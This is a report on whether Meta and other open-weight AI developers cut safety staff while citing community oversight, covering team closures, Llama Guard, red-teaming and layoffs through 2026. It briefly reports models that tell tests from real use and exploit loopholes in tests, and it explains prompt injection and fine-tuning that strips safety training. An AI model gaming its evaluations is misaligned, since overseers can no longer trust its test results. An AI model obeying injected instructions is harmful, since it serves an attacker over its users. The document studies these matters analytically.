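# Whether open-weight AI developers cut their safety teams while citing community oversight

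## What would count as replacing safety staff with community oversight

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released weights, and OpenAI and Google have done so for some of their models. Others, including Anthropic, keep their weights on servers they control and sell access to the models.

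Companies that publish model weights often say that outside researchers and programmers help make the models safe. Critics suspect that some of these companies have used this as a reason to employ fewer safety staff. The suspicion is plausible, but companies cut staff for many reasons and seldom explain them fully. Judging any case requires knowing which parts of the safety staff's work outsiders could take over, and what evidence would show that a company cut staff because it was relying on outsiders rather than for some other reason.

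### What outsiders can and cannot take over

A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly with the Chinese developer Z.AI. The developer of a closed model lets customers reach it only through an interface, so it can screen users, filter requests, watch for abuse and repair the model for everyone at once. After an open release it can do none of this, and any corrected version it publishes helps only those who choose to install it.

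Safeguards inside the weights are fragile too. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. An attacker doesn't need to collect these examples, because the model can generate them. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken the safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

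This makes the work done before release matter more for an open model than for a closed one. That work begins with the training data, from which staff can filter hazardous material, such as texts useful for making weapons. Tse and colleagues rate filtering among the most durable defences available, because fine-tuning cannot restore a capability that the model never acquired. Filtering has gaps, since a user can still give a filtered model dangerous information through a search tool. Outsiders cannot do the original filtering because training is over by the time they receive the weights, and usually they have never seen the data.

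Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is a partial exception. Outsiders can retrain their own copies and share the result, but they cannot change the copies other people hold.

Outsiders may well be better than insiders at red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its faults. There are more of them, and with the weights they can use the same tools as an attacker instead of probing the model through an interface. But unless the developer gives them early access, they can't start until the weights are released, when attackers can start too.

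Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could give real help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. For open models, Tse and colleagues want developers to test the worst case by having staff fine-tune their own model maliciously and see what a well-equipped attacker could get out of it. The result mainly helps developers decide whether to release the weights at all. An outsider who runs the same test a month after release may learn the same thing, but too late to inform that decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. That is a reason to want more skilled testers, whether or not the developer employs them.

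A developer can let outsiders examine a model before releasing its weights. According to the framework Z.AI helped write, vetted security partners examined its model GLM-5.3 first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This removes much of the timing problem, but the developer still needs staff to choose the partners, give them access and act on what they find.

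### The argument for community oversight

The strongest argument for community oversight is that safety depends at least as much on the system around a model as on the model itself, not that volunteers will do a company's work for free. On this view, hospitals, schools and banks face different risks, and the people who build for them know those risks better than the model's developer does. They can guard against those risks properly only if they can inspect and modify the model. A large, varied group of reviewers will also find flaws that a small, uniform group misses.

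*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) makes this case at length. It records the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. Its co-authors include employees of Meta, Mistral and Google DeepMind. The paper argues that a closed interface may withhold the probability scores a model attaches to its outputs, which outsiders need to compute certain standard measures of how well a safety filter works. It adds that builders who hold the model themselves don't have to worry that the developer will change it overnight and disrupt their safeguards. The paper also draws on computer security, where, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, specialists generally agree that publishing security tools helps defenders more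 than it helps attackers.

François and colleagues write that the safety of the underlying model "remains crucial", and they make no case for smaller safety teams. They focused on people who build applications, so they left most work on pre-training (the long first stage of training) for later research and largely excluded the question of who is responsible for harm. They also observe that people who build on open models often start with fewer safeguards, because most closed models come with some filters built in. The Convening therefore offers no support to a developer that cites it while dismissing the people who filter its training data.

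Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry open letter dated July 24, makes the same argument more briefly. It was written while US officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. Its signatories hold that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", since a broad community can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The letter does not specify how much safety work a developer should do before release, or how many people should do it.

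Reports differ on how many companies signed the letter because more kept signing. The launch-day copy, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 names, and Fortune (2026) reported that figure. PPC Land, a news site, later reported 77, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235. By August 3 Microsoft counted more than 270, and its copy of the letter lists 273. Meta and Mistral signed at the start, and Google and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic is not on the list.

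Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days in a post on the company's website. He agreed with much of the letter, but not that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker might weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to organise. Anthropic has an interest here because it sells closed models, and the letter's general claim is more hedged ("may be") than the one he rejects. His example is still relevant to community oversight, because finding a fault after release is worth little unless it can be repaired before it causes harm.

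Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, offered a blunter version in 2022. In Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, an interview from that November, its chief executive described the company as a catalyst for a community and said that managing the whole community is not how open source works. Asked about misuse, he called caution a valid view but likened it to a religious rule against anything that might lead to sin, and he argued that ten weeks of Stable Diffusion in the hands of the forum 4chan had done little damage. Sifted quoted him as saying that some people are "simply unpleasant and weird", which comes close to blaming users for misuse. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued instead that year that Stability AI shared responsibility for the harm, as did OpenAI for its own image generator. By Mostaque's account the company had been properly running for only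 a year, so there was probably little earlier safety effort to reduce, and none of this is evidence of a cut. He also acknowledged that open-source software can have thousands of contributors whereas a team of two to ten people can make a model, which weakens the comparison between them.

### Three claims in one

Statements like these tend to merge three claims that need quite different evidence.

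Outsiders will probably find faults in a released model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has taken the position that whoever builds an application has a duty to make it safe. That duty does not depend on community oversight, since a hospital would owe its patients a safe chatbot even if nobody else ever examined the underlying model. The claim that the developer may therefore do less is the only one of the three about staffing, and it does not follow from either of the others.

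Community oversight replaces safety staff only if the developer does less safety work because it counts on outsiders. If anything, outsiders who find faults give internal staff more work, because someone has to reproduce the reports, decide which ones matter and train the next model differently. Filtering the training data also falls to the developer, since people who build applications on the model can't do it. A developer could sincerely believe that outsiders find faults and that application builders are responsible for safety, and still hire more safety staff every year, in which case the outside work would complement the internal work.

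### The test

A case counts as substitution here if three things are true of it:

1. The developer's internal safety effort fell.
2. The developer publicly relied on outsiders to oversee its models in the same period.
3. Something links the two, such as a document, a stated reason, or a sequence of events that other causes do not explain.

Internal safety effort means the people, money and computing power that a developer itself devotes to making its models safe. The closure of a dedicated safety team, such as Meta's in 2023, may therefore indicate a fall in effort but does not measure it. For example, a company that dismisses ten red-teamers and pays a contractor for the same work has cut staff but largely maintained its safety effort.

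A developer must have publicly relied on community oversight early enough to help explain the cuts to its safety staff. A statement that builders are responsible for their applications does not meet this condition alone, though it may partly support the case. Signing the July 2026 letter cannot help explain a dismissal in 2023, and it is weak evidence in any case because companies with very different safety records signed the same text.

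The main difficulty is showing that a developer cut safety staff because it was relying on community oversight. An internal memo that gives community testing as the reason for a cut would settle the question, and a public explanation in those terms would come close. Timing alone is much weaker evidence, because open developers praise their communities so often that almost any cut will fall near some such statement. For timing to be convincing, the developer would have to drop exactly the tasks that it says outsiders now perform, while its other departments, and comparable closed developers, keep theirs.

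Every case has four other possible explanations. The company may be laying off staff everywhere, in which case the safety staff's share of the workforce should hold roughly steady. It may have moved safety staff into product teams, in which case the same people should be doing similar work there. A young company may never have had a safety team to cut. Or the company may have changed its strategy, for instance by giving up long-term research for products, in which case research groups unrelated to safety should shrink too. These causes can also occur alongside substitution, which makes a clear conclusion even less likely.

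The test is strict and will miss some cases. A company that relied on outsiders but never wrote this down would count as unproven. So would a company that never hired safety staff because it relied on the community from the start, since its staffing never fell. But the suspicion is that developers cut their staff, which the test can detect.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an open developer goes from 40 safety staff among 1,000 employees to 30 among 1,500 over two years. A similar closed developer starts with the same share of safety staff.

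| Invented figures | Before | After | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open developer | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 30 of 1,500 (2%) | −2 points |
| Closed developer | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 75 of 3,000 (2.5%) | −1.5 points |

The open developer's workforce grew by half while its safety staff shrank by a quarter, so the share of its workforce in safety halved, a fall of 2 percentage points. The closed developer's share fell by 1.5 points, even though it had no community to rely on for oversight. If whatever caused that fall affected the open developer equally, openness can explain only the remaining half a point.

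The result may be clearer in headcount. The open developer now has 30 safety staff. It would have 60 at its old share of 4%, and 37.5 at the closed developer's new share of 2.5%. So 22.5 of the 30-person shortfall fits a decline that both companies share, and the remaining 7.5 goes beyond it.

Even those 7.5 are still unexplained. They might reflect reliance on the community, a bad year, or a new head of research with other priorities. The comparison also assumes that the two companies would have changed by the same amount without openness. If the closed developer had some special reason to cut deeply, it is a poor baseline, and openness could account for more than half a point. Real counts are messier than these, and a single comparison is weak evidence.

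Reorganisation can also make staff counts misleading. Suppose the open developer dissolves its safety team and moves all 30 members into its product groups. The number of dedicated safety staff on the organisation chart falls from 30 to zero, and a newspaper could truthfully report that the company has no safety team. If all 30 still test and train models for safety full time, the company is doing as much safety work as before. If each now spends half the week on product features, safety work falls to the equivalent of 15 full-time staff. The announcement would read the same in both cases. Even a count of hours would be incomplete, because a tester who reports to the manager responsible for the launch date may find it harder to delay the launch.

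## Meta from 2022 to 2024: two teams dissolved while Llama was opened

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into the group that builds its generative AI products. Between those dates, it released the first Llama language models and began to argue publicly that open models are safer because so many outsiders examine them. Because Meta dissolved a safety team and praised outside testers in the same year, it is an obvious case for checking whether outside testing replaced internal safety work.

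### Responsible Innovation

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to look for ways the company's products might harm society. Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that the team had around two dozen people, including engineers and ethicists. They advised product teams and consulted outside academics, privacy specialists and users. According to Sinclair, in *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, the team's former leader Zvika Krieger said it had a part in Facebook's decision not to let users of its dating app filter people by race.

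The Wall Street Journal reported on 8 September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. A long extract from that report survives in Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*. In it the Meta spokesman Eric Porterfield says that the company remains committed to the team's goals but believes its resources for safe and ethical design are better spent on "more issue-specific teams". (Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society' in its* has Meta giving no reason at all, which the extract contradicts.)

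It is unclear how many people lost their jobs. Porterfield said that most would continue similar work elsewhere at Meta, though without a guarantee of a new post. "Most" of two dozen could mean anywhere from 13 to 23 people. CNET's report, which reappears in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, says the "vast majority" of the team would continue their former work, which suggests a number closer to 23.

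Meta was under financial pressure. In July 2022 it had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that teams were "going to shrink". By September, as Taylor notes, Meta's shares had lost more than half their value since January. The team had also lost its protectors inside the company. Krieger had left earlier that year, and Michael Schroepfer, the chief technology officer who had particularly supported the team, had announced his departure in 2021.

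The first Llama came out five months after this closure, so reliance on Llama's users can't explain it. People who download a language model also couldn't have taken over the team's job, which was to influence the design of Facebook and Instagram from within. If anything, the closure made Meta less open to outsiders, since the team had been one way for academics and users to affect its products.

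### Responsible AI

The second team declined over a longer period. Accounts differ on when it began. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an architect of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, took charge of responsible AI in 2018 and left in 2021. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team To Focus More On Generative* dates the team to 2019.

Its members looked for problems in how Meta trained its AI systems. They checked, for example, whether the training data was varied enough to avoid mistakes in moderating posts. They also published more than 20 "system cards", documents that explain to the public how a recommendation system on Facebook or Instagram works.

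The only figures for the team's size come from a Business Insider investigation of October 2023, as summarised in Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost, Responsible AI Team Shrinks*. The Benzinga article was produced partly with AI tools, so the numbers deserve some caution. According to the summary, the team began with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and had shrunk to an estimated 25 by the time of the investigation.

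The shrinking followed a reorganisation in June 2022, when Meta (2022) announced that it was breaking up its central AI organisation and giving product groups ownership of the AI systems they used. The Responsible AI team moved to a group called Social Impact. Jerome Pesenti, the vice president who had planned the change, had concluded that a central organisation made it hard to integrate AI deeply into the products. He left Meta in June.

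The team lost staff after the merger with Social Impact, during mass layoffs that Zuckerberg justified as a drive for efficiency. Its purpose also shifted towards legal compliance, which one insider described to Business Insider as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti called the shift "reasonable" but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it. Business Insider also reported that the team had little autonomy, that it had to negotiate at length before it could start anything, and that the 2023 restructuring, which included layoffs, left "a shell of a team".

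The team shrank from nearly 40 people to 25, a loss of well over a third. Business Insider's figures don't separate the people Meta dismissed from those who resigned or transferred. General layoffs could account for a good part of the decline, but they could account for all of it only if Meta as a whole had also lost more than a third of its employees.

On 18 November 2023 The Information, a technology news site, cited an internal post in reporting that Meta was splitting up what remained of the team. Most members would join the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February. Others would go to AI infrastructure, which Verdict describes as the division that works on the systems and tools needed to develop and run AI products. None of the press accounts mentions dismissals at this stage. The documented staff losses came from the earlier layoffs, which drew much less attention than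 the breakup.

Meta told Reuters in an emailed statement that it broke up the team to bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies (Kaur, 2023, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*). A spokesperson added that the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs".

Neither the statement nor the press accounts of the internal post mention outside developers, researchers or community testing. Reuters' first story cited The Information's report that Meta was diverting more resources to generative AI. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* mentions Meta's heavy investment in open-source models as background to the move, not as the reason for it. These accounts only summarise the post, so they could have left out a line about outsiders, but an announcement that volunteers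 would take over the safety staff's work would have been the most newsworthy part of it.

### What Meta said about openness

Meta had made researchers apply for access to the first Llama, and received more than 100,000 requests. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) said in the announcement it believed the open approach was "safer", because developers and researchers could stress-test the models and solve problems quickly "as a community".

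In the next sentence, Meta wrote that by seeing how others use the models, "our own teams can learn from them, improve those tools, and fix vulnerabilities". This is more relevant to staffing because it describes outside work as a complement to internal work, with Meta's own employees making the fixes.

In the same announcement, Meta said that its staff had red-teamed the models, that it had commissioned third parties to do the same, and that it would "continue to invest in safety through fine-tuning and benchmarking". The internal and third-party red-teaming both count towards Meta's own safety effort because Meta paid for them. Meta also published a guide for people building applications and a policy prohibiting certain uses, but these concern the duties of builders and users (downstream responsibility) rather than community oversight.

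On 7 December 2023, 19 days after the news about the Responsible AI team, Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools and tests. In *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), Meta wrote, "The people building AI systems can't address the challenges of AI in a vacuum". The sentence introduces tools and tests that Meta's own staff had made and wanted others to use and improve. It is also the line most useful to a critic, who could read it, so soon after the November news, as an admission that Meta was handing its safety work to others. The shorter newsroom version, *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023), gives the purpose as building trust in the developers who work with open models. Neither version mentions the Responsible AI team.

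Purple Llama included CyberSec Eval, a set of tests that measure how often a language model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with a cyberattack. Meta's first results showed meaningful risks of both kinds. Meta published the tests nearly five months after Llama 2's weights, so they could inform only later releases.

Willison (2023) was disappointed that the project's materials mentioned prompt injection only once and wrongly described it as an attempt to get round content restrictions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an application passes to the model, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the application's developer. Meta had said it wanted outside criticism of this sort, but someone at Meta would still have to correct the guide.

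Meta made its most confident public case for openness in July 2024. In a company post that month, quoted in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024), Meta predicted that open source would "lead to more safe AI outcomes across society". Zuckerberg similarly wrote in an open letter, excerpted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, that open source would ensure that people could deploy the technology "more evenly and safely across society" and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. These claims are about how openness affects society, and their truth does not depend on how many safety researchers Meta employed.

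### Llama Guard

Llama Guard is the part of Purple Llama that most resembles a replacement for internal safety work. It is a separate classifier that flags harmful inputs to another model and harmful outputs from it. Meta's researchers made it by training the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further on a fairly small dataset. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that the classifier matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public benchmarks, ToxicChat and one from OpenAI.

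A chatbot developer gives Llama Guard a list of risk categories and the text to check. Llama Guard labels the text safe or unsafe and lists any categories it falls into. The chatbot can run it twice in each exchange, on the user's message before the main model receives it and on the model's reply before the user sees it. If either text fails, the chatbot can refuse or substitute another answer.

The builder can change the categories without retraining anything, by rewriting the list or adding a few examples. A pharmacy could allow questions about drug doses that a children's homework app should block. Meta can't make that choice well for both, and François and colleagues make this point in arguing that safety depends on the system around a model.

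Llama Guard can be read as an internal investment in safety that benefits people outside the company. Meta paid people to define the categories, assemble the data and train the classifier, then gave the result away. Otherwise, thousands of small builders would each have had to make their own filter, and many would have gone without one.

It can also be read as a transfer of work from Meta to builders. A company that sells access to a closed model can run the filters itself, pay for the computing power and answer for the failures. Meta instead advised builders to check and filter all inputs and outputs, and supplied a tool for doing so. Builders have to install the tool, choose the categories and pay to run it. For an application that uses the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, that means running a second model of the same size. Meta also encouraged researchers to develop and adapt the classifier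 further. Anyone who downloads Llama to misuse it will leave the filter off.

The two readings are compatible, because a company can invest in a tool that also shifts work to its users. On either reading, developers who build on Llama have more safety work to do than customers of a closed model. But Meta substituted their work for its own only if it then did less itself, for instance by training its next model less carefully because Llama Guard would catch the failures. Meta's technical papers give some evidence on this.

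### Safety work on the models themselves

Meta trained Llama 2's chat versions on examples written specifically for safety and red-teamed the models. According to the technical paper *Llama 2* (2023), the red-teamers were employees, contract workers and outside vendors, who worked in several rounds over several months. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, puts their number at 350, from a range of professions. They wrote prompts on subjects such as human trafficking, racial discrimination and privacy violations.

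The researchers measured progress by how many prompts per hour one tester could find that drew a forbidden response. On the seven-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. They also tracked what share of the harmful prompts found in one round no longer worked on the next version of the model.

Those figures come from Meta, and a falling rate might partly mean that testers were running out of ideas. The *Llama 2* paper also acknowledges that its safety comparisons with other companies' models used content standards that probably favoured Meta's own. Independent evidence supports the figures, though. *HarmBench* (2024), a standardised test of how well models resist attempts to make them misbehave, found the Llama 2 chat models among the most robust to many of the attacks. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, an outside researcher's review,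 described the release as a substantial expansion on the first Llama in safety training, among other things.

The 350 red-teamers show why headcount is a poor measure of total effort. They outnumbered the Responsible AI team at its largest by roughly nine to one, but they didn't all work on this full time. If each had contributed one week, the total would be about seven person-years, less than half of what 15 full-time employees do in a year. At two months each, it would be about 58 person-years, nearly four times what those 15 employees do. The effort spent testing one model family could therefore have been much smaller or much larger than the effort lost from the Responsible AI team.

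All of this happened before the November 2023 breakup. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, describes what Meta did afterwards. Meta's researchers wrote that their safety work began in pre-training, which outsiders can't redo. They then trained the models to follow specific safety policies while remaining helpful, and checked the effects separately for different languages, long documents, tool use, and images and other media.

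They also tested for "uplift" in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons, meaning the additional risk a model creates compared with existing technology, such as a web search. They continued red-teaming too. The paper describes the work on the model itself first and the classifiers that builders can customise last.

Eight months after Meta split up the Responsible AI team, and seven months after it released Llama Guard, it was still doing the kinds of safety work that outsiders can't do or would do too late. This is good evidence that Meta did not hand all of its safety work to outsiders, but it doesn't show that Meta did each task as thoroughly as before, or with as many people.

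### What critics made of the 2023 breakup

Ross Kelly, in ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*, wrote that Meta had "more or less" completely gutted the team. He granted that placing ethics staff inside product teams could bring other voices into development. But he thought Meta's real motive was to catch up with Microsoft and Google in generative AI, and that it was disregarding safety to do so. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill had told The Information that the company would continue to "prioritize and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the reassigned staff would keep supporting that work across Meta.

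Analysts interviewed by Esther Ajao for TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* offered a wider range of motives. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that the team may not have contributed enough to revenue. He also wondered whether Meta expected new American and European rules to make legal compliance more pressing than advice from its own ethicists, which would fit the team's earlier turn towards compliance. Nikhil Lai of the research firm Forrester attributed the change to Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency".

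Some observers approved of the change. The trade publication Computing compared it to moving security checks from the end of a software project to an early stage. Kashyap Kompella, another of Ajao's interviewees, also thought it made sense to put ethics staff closer to engineers, but said that a company still needs a separate layer of governance for risk, legal and compliance matters. His point applies even if Meta kept every member of the team.

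None of these people suggested that Meta expected Llama's users to do the team's work. Ajao thought Meta's influence in open-source AI made the closure look "counterproductive", so she saw openness as a reason to keep the team. She also noted that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team that March.

### Applying the test

Substitution requires, first, that internal safety effort fell. Meta's dedicated teams shrank and then disappeared. Its total effort is harder to judge, and the breakup may have increased it for some products and reduced it for others. The Responsible AI team had spent much of its time on the systems that recommend posts on Facebook and Instagram. If its members did continue safety work in the generative AI group, Llama gained reviewers in November 2023 and the social networks lost them. The best-supported decline, from nearly 40 people to about 25, came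 before the breakup.

Meta met the second condition, public reliance on outsiders, from July 2023, so the condition can apply to the November breakup but not to the earlier Responsible Innovation closure. Meta met it only weakly, because it described outsiders as helping its own teams.

The third condition requires something that links the two, and here the case fails on the available evidence. No stated reason mentions the community. That leaves the sequence of events:

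| Date | Safety teams | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Responsible AI joins Social Impact | |
| September 2022 | Meta disbands Responsible Innovation | |
| February 2023 | | First Llama |
| July 2023 | | Llama 2, with the claim that openness is safer |
| By October 2023 | Responsible AI is down to about 25 people | |
| November 2023 | Meta splits up Responsible AI | |
| December 2023 | | Purple Llama and Llama Guard |
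| July 2024 | | Llama 3 paper and Zuckerberg's letter |

The November breakup came four months after one statement about the value of outside help and 19 days before another. But Meta began moving responsibility staff into other groups in June 2022, before Llama existed, and gave much the same explanation both times, that AI specialists should be closer to the products. Because Meta was using this explanation before it had the models, it is unlikely to be a cover for relying on their users. The cuts also continued after Meta grew warier of openness. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*), and Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation that October (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*).

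The two dissolved teams also did different work from the outsiders, who were stress-testing Llama. The teams had mostly been scrutinising Facebook and Instagram, and downloading Llama doesn't give a programmer the access to Instagram's recommendation system needed to write a system card for it. The work that did overlap was red-teaming language models, which Meta continued to fund.

Other causes are enough to explain why Meta dissolved the two teams. Its revenue was falling in 2022, it laid off staff across the company, and in 2023 it moved resources into generative AI. Confidence in community oversight might still have made it easier for an executive to leave 15 posts unfilled, but nothing published so far supports that, so the case remains unproven.

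The most useful evidence of whether Meta cut or reorganised the two teams would be a list of their members, showing who left the company and what the others were working on a year later. If the 25 people who remained in Responsible AI still spent all their time on safety in November 2024, Meta had reorganised them, but any of that time moved to product features would count as a cut. The budget for contractors and red-teaming vendors would show whether paid outside work had replaced any lost safety work.

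It would also help to know who could delay a launch. The Responsible AI team reportedly had little autonomy even when it was separate, so its members may have lost less independence than readers of the headlines would assume. Some evidence should already be public, because the team had published more than 20 system cards, which need updating as the recommendation systems change. If Meta kept updating them after November 2023, someone there was still doing that part of the team's job.

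## Meta in 2025 and 2026: further cuts, closed models and new safety hires

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 in April 2025 and then no other open language model for 16 months. During that gap it built a more capable model, Muse Spark, but did not release its weights. This change helps test whether Meta had done little safety work because it relied on the people who download its models to find problems. If so, it should have done more once its best model was closed.

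Press reports make it hard to tell whether Meta cut its safety teams, because they use "safety" and "risk" for three kinds of work. Product risk reviewers examine new features of Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook for privacy problems or harm to children. Researchers develop new AI methods, whether or not these concern safety. Model safety staff test the AI models and train them to refuse harmful requests. People who download a model could take over some of the model safety work but none of the product reviews. Meta cut product reviewers and researchers in 2025, but the evidence on model safety staff suggests, if anything, that it added some.

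### Automated risk reviews

Until 2025, human reviewers did almost all of Meta's product risk reviews, and an update could not reach billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself then confirms that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides when to ask for a human review.

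Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the system's decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating decisions about youth risk, violent content, falsehoods and AI safety. Both accounts can be true if most questions in those areas are routine. However, someone has to judge whether a project is low-risk before anyone has looked at it closely, and Meta was relying on a questionnaire and the team that wanted to launch for much of that judgment.

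Zvika Krieger, who had led the Responsible Innovation team that Meta closed in 2022, made a similar objection. He told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not evaluate them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks, but accepted that automation could streamline reviews up to a point. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thought automation could reduce duplicated effort, but also wanted people to check the system.

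Meta gave speed as its reason. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams" and simplifying decisions. The documents suggest that the change would affect users in the European Union less, because Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of product and data decisions there. That exception is consistent with the EU's stricter rules for online platforms and has no obvious connection with open models.

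Meta was therefore planning to replace reviewers with software, and nobody proposed having outsiders do the reviews. The only possible overlap with model safety is that AI safety was mentioned among the areas to be automated, which could refer either to AI features inside Meta's apps or to the models behind them.

### The October 2025 layoffs

On 22 October 2025 Meta confirmed it was cutting about 600 AI jobs. According to AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025), the cuts affected the Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), product-related AI and AI infrastructure. Meta spared TBD Lab, a newer unit working on superintelligence, and kept hiring for it. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, encouraged affected employees to apply for other jobs at the company.

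None of the three units was a safety team. But Meta had moved members of its Responsible AI team into the generative AI and AI infrastructure groups in 2023, so some people who worked on model safety may still have lost their jobs.

The next day Meta told employees in its risk organisation that it was eliminating jobs there too. Shibu gives no number, but CPO Magazine cites several insiders who told the New York Times that Meta was dismissing or reassigning at least 100 privacy compliance staff. The risk-review staff cut that week checked products for legal and privacy problems, so the cuts are not evidence about who was testing Meta's language models.

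Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that it is also unclear whether those 100 people were among the 600. Meta had 75,945 employees that June, so 600 jobs came to about 0.8% of its workforce. The 100 were presumably a much larger share of the risk organisation, but Radical Compliance did not know how many people worked in compliance at Meta, and the percentage can't be calculated without that number.

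Protti again attributed the reduction in reviewers to automation. Five months after the first reports of the plan, he told staff that routine processes no longer needed as many people. Another Meta executive, Rob Sherman, had written in June that the software flagged the legal and policy requirements that applied to a product and saved experts time, but did not make decisions about risk. That is hard to reconcile with the "instant decision" in the internal slide.

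The teams affected seem to be those responsible for complying with Meta's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, in which the company paid $5 billion and accepted independent audits every other year until 2039. If Meta was relying on outsiders to catch mistakes in its privacy reviews, they would have been these auditors rather than a community of volunteers.

Larger cuts followed in 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta cut between 10% and 15% of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, in January and about 700 jobs across at least five divisions in March. On 20 May it cut about 8,000 more, roughly a tenth of its staff. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) draws on a Reuters investigation to describe the plan behind the May layoffs. Meta had considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60% and giving the work to AI agents. Meta then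 found from its own data that the agents produced far more code but few additional features, and Mark Zuckerberg cancelled a second round of layoffs planned for November. These totals don't show how many safety staff were cut. If model safety teams also lost about a tenth of their people in May, the company-wide layoff would explain it.

### Keeping the best models closed

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing risks and careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" (Fortune, 2025). A year earlier, he had argued that openness would make AI's effects safer and more even. Now he was saying that releasing weights could itself be dangerous, which is close to the opposite of relying on outsiders for safety.

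Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta said it had rebuilt its AI systems from the ground up over the previous nine months (Fortune, 2026), which puts the start of the work in the month of Zuckerberg's post. At launch, users could reach the model only through Meta's own assistant, Meta AI. They could not download the weights, and outside developers could not build on the model through a programming interface (API).

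Safety may not have been the whole reason for the gap in Meta's open releases. When Meta announced a return to open models in August 2026, Axios linked the timing to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that built Muse, now being up and running. The new lab may have needed some of that time to produce a model worth releasing.

### The new safety teams and their tests

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on the day of the launch, describes the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework. This safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities Meta tests for and what it does when it finds them. It replaced an earlier version, the Frontier AI Framework, and added "loss of control", the risk that a model escapes or undermines human oversight. Meta also committed to publishing a safety report for its most capable models. On paper, it applies the same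 standards whether it releases a frontier model openly, sells access to it or keeps it closed.

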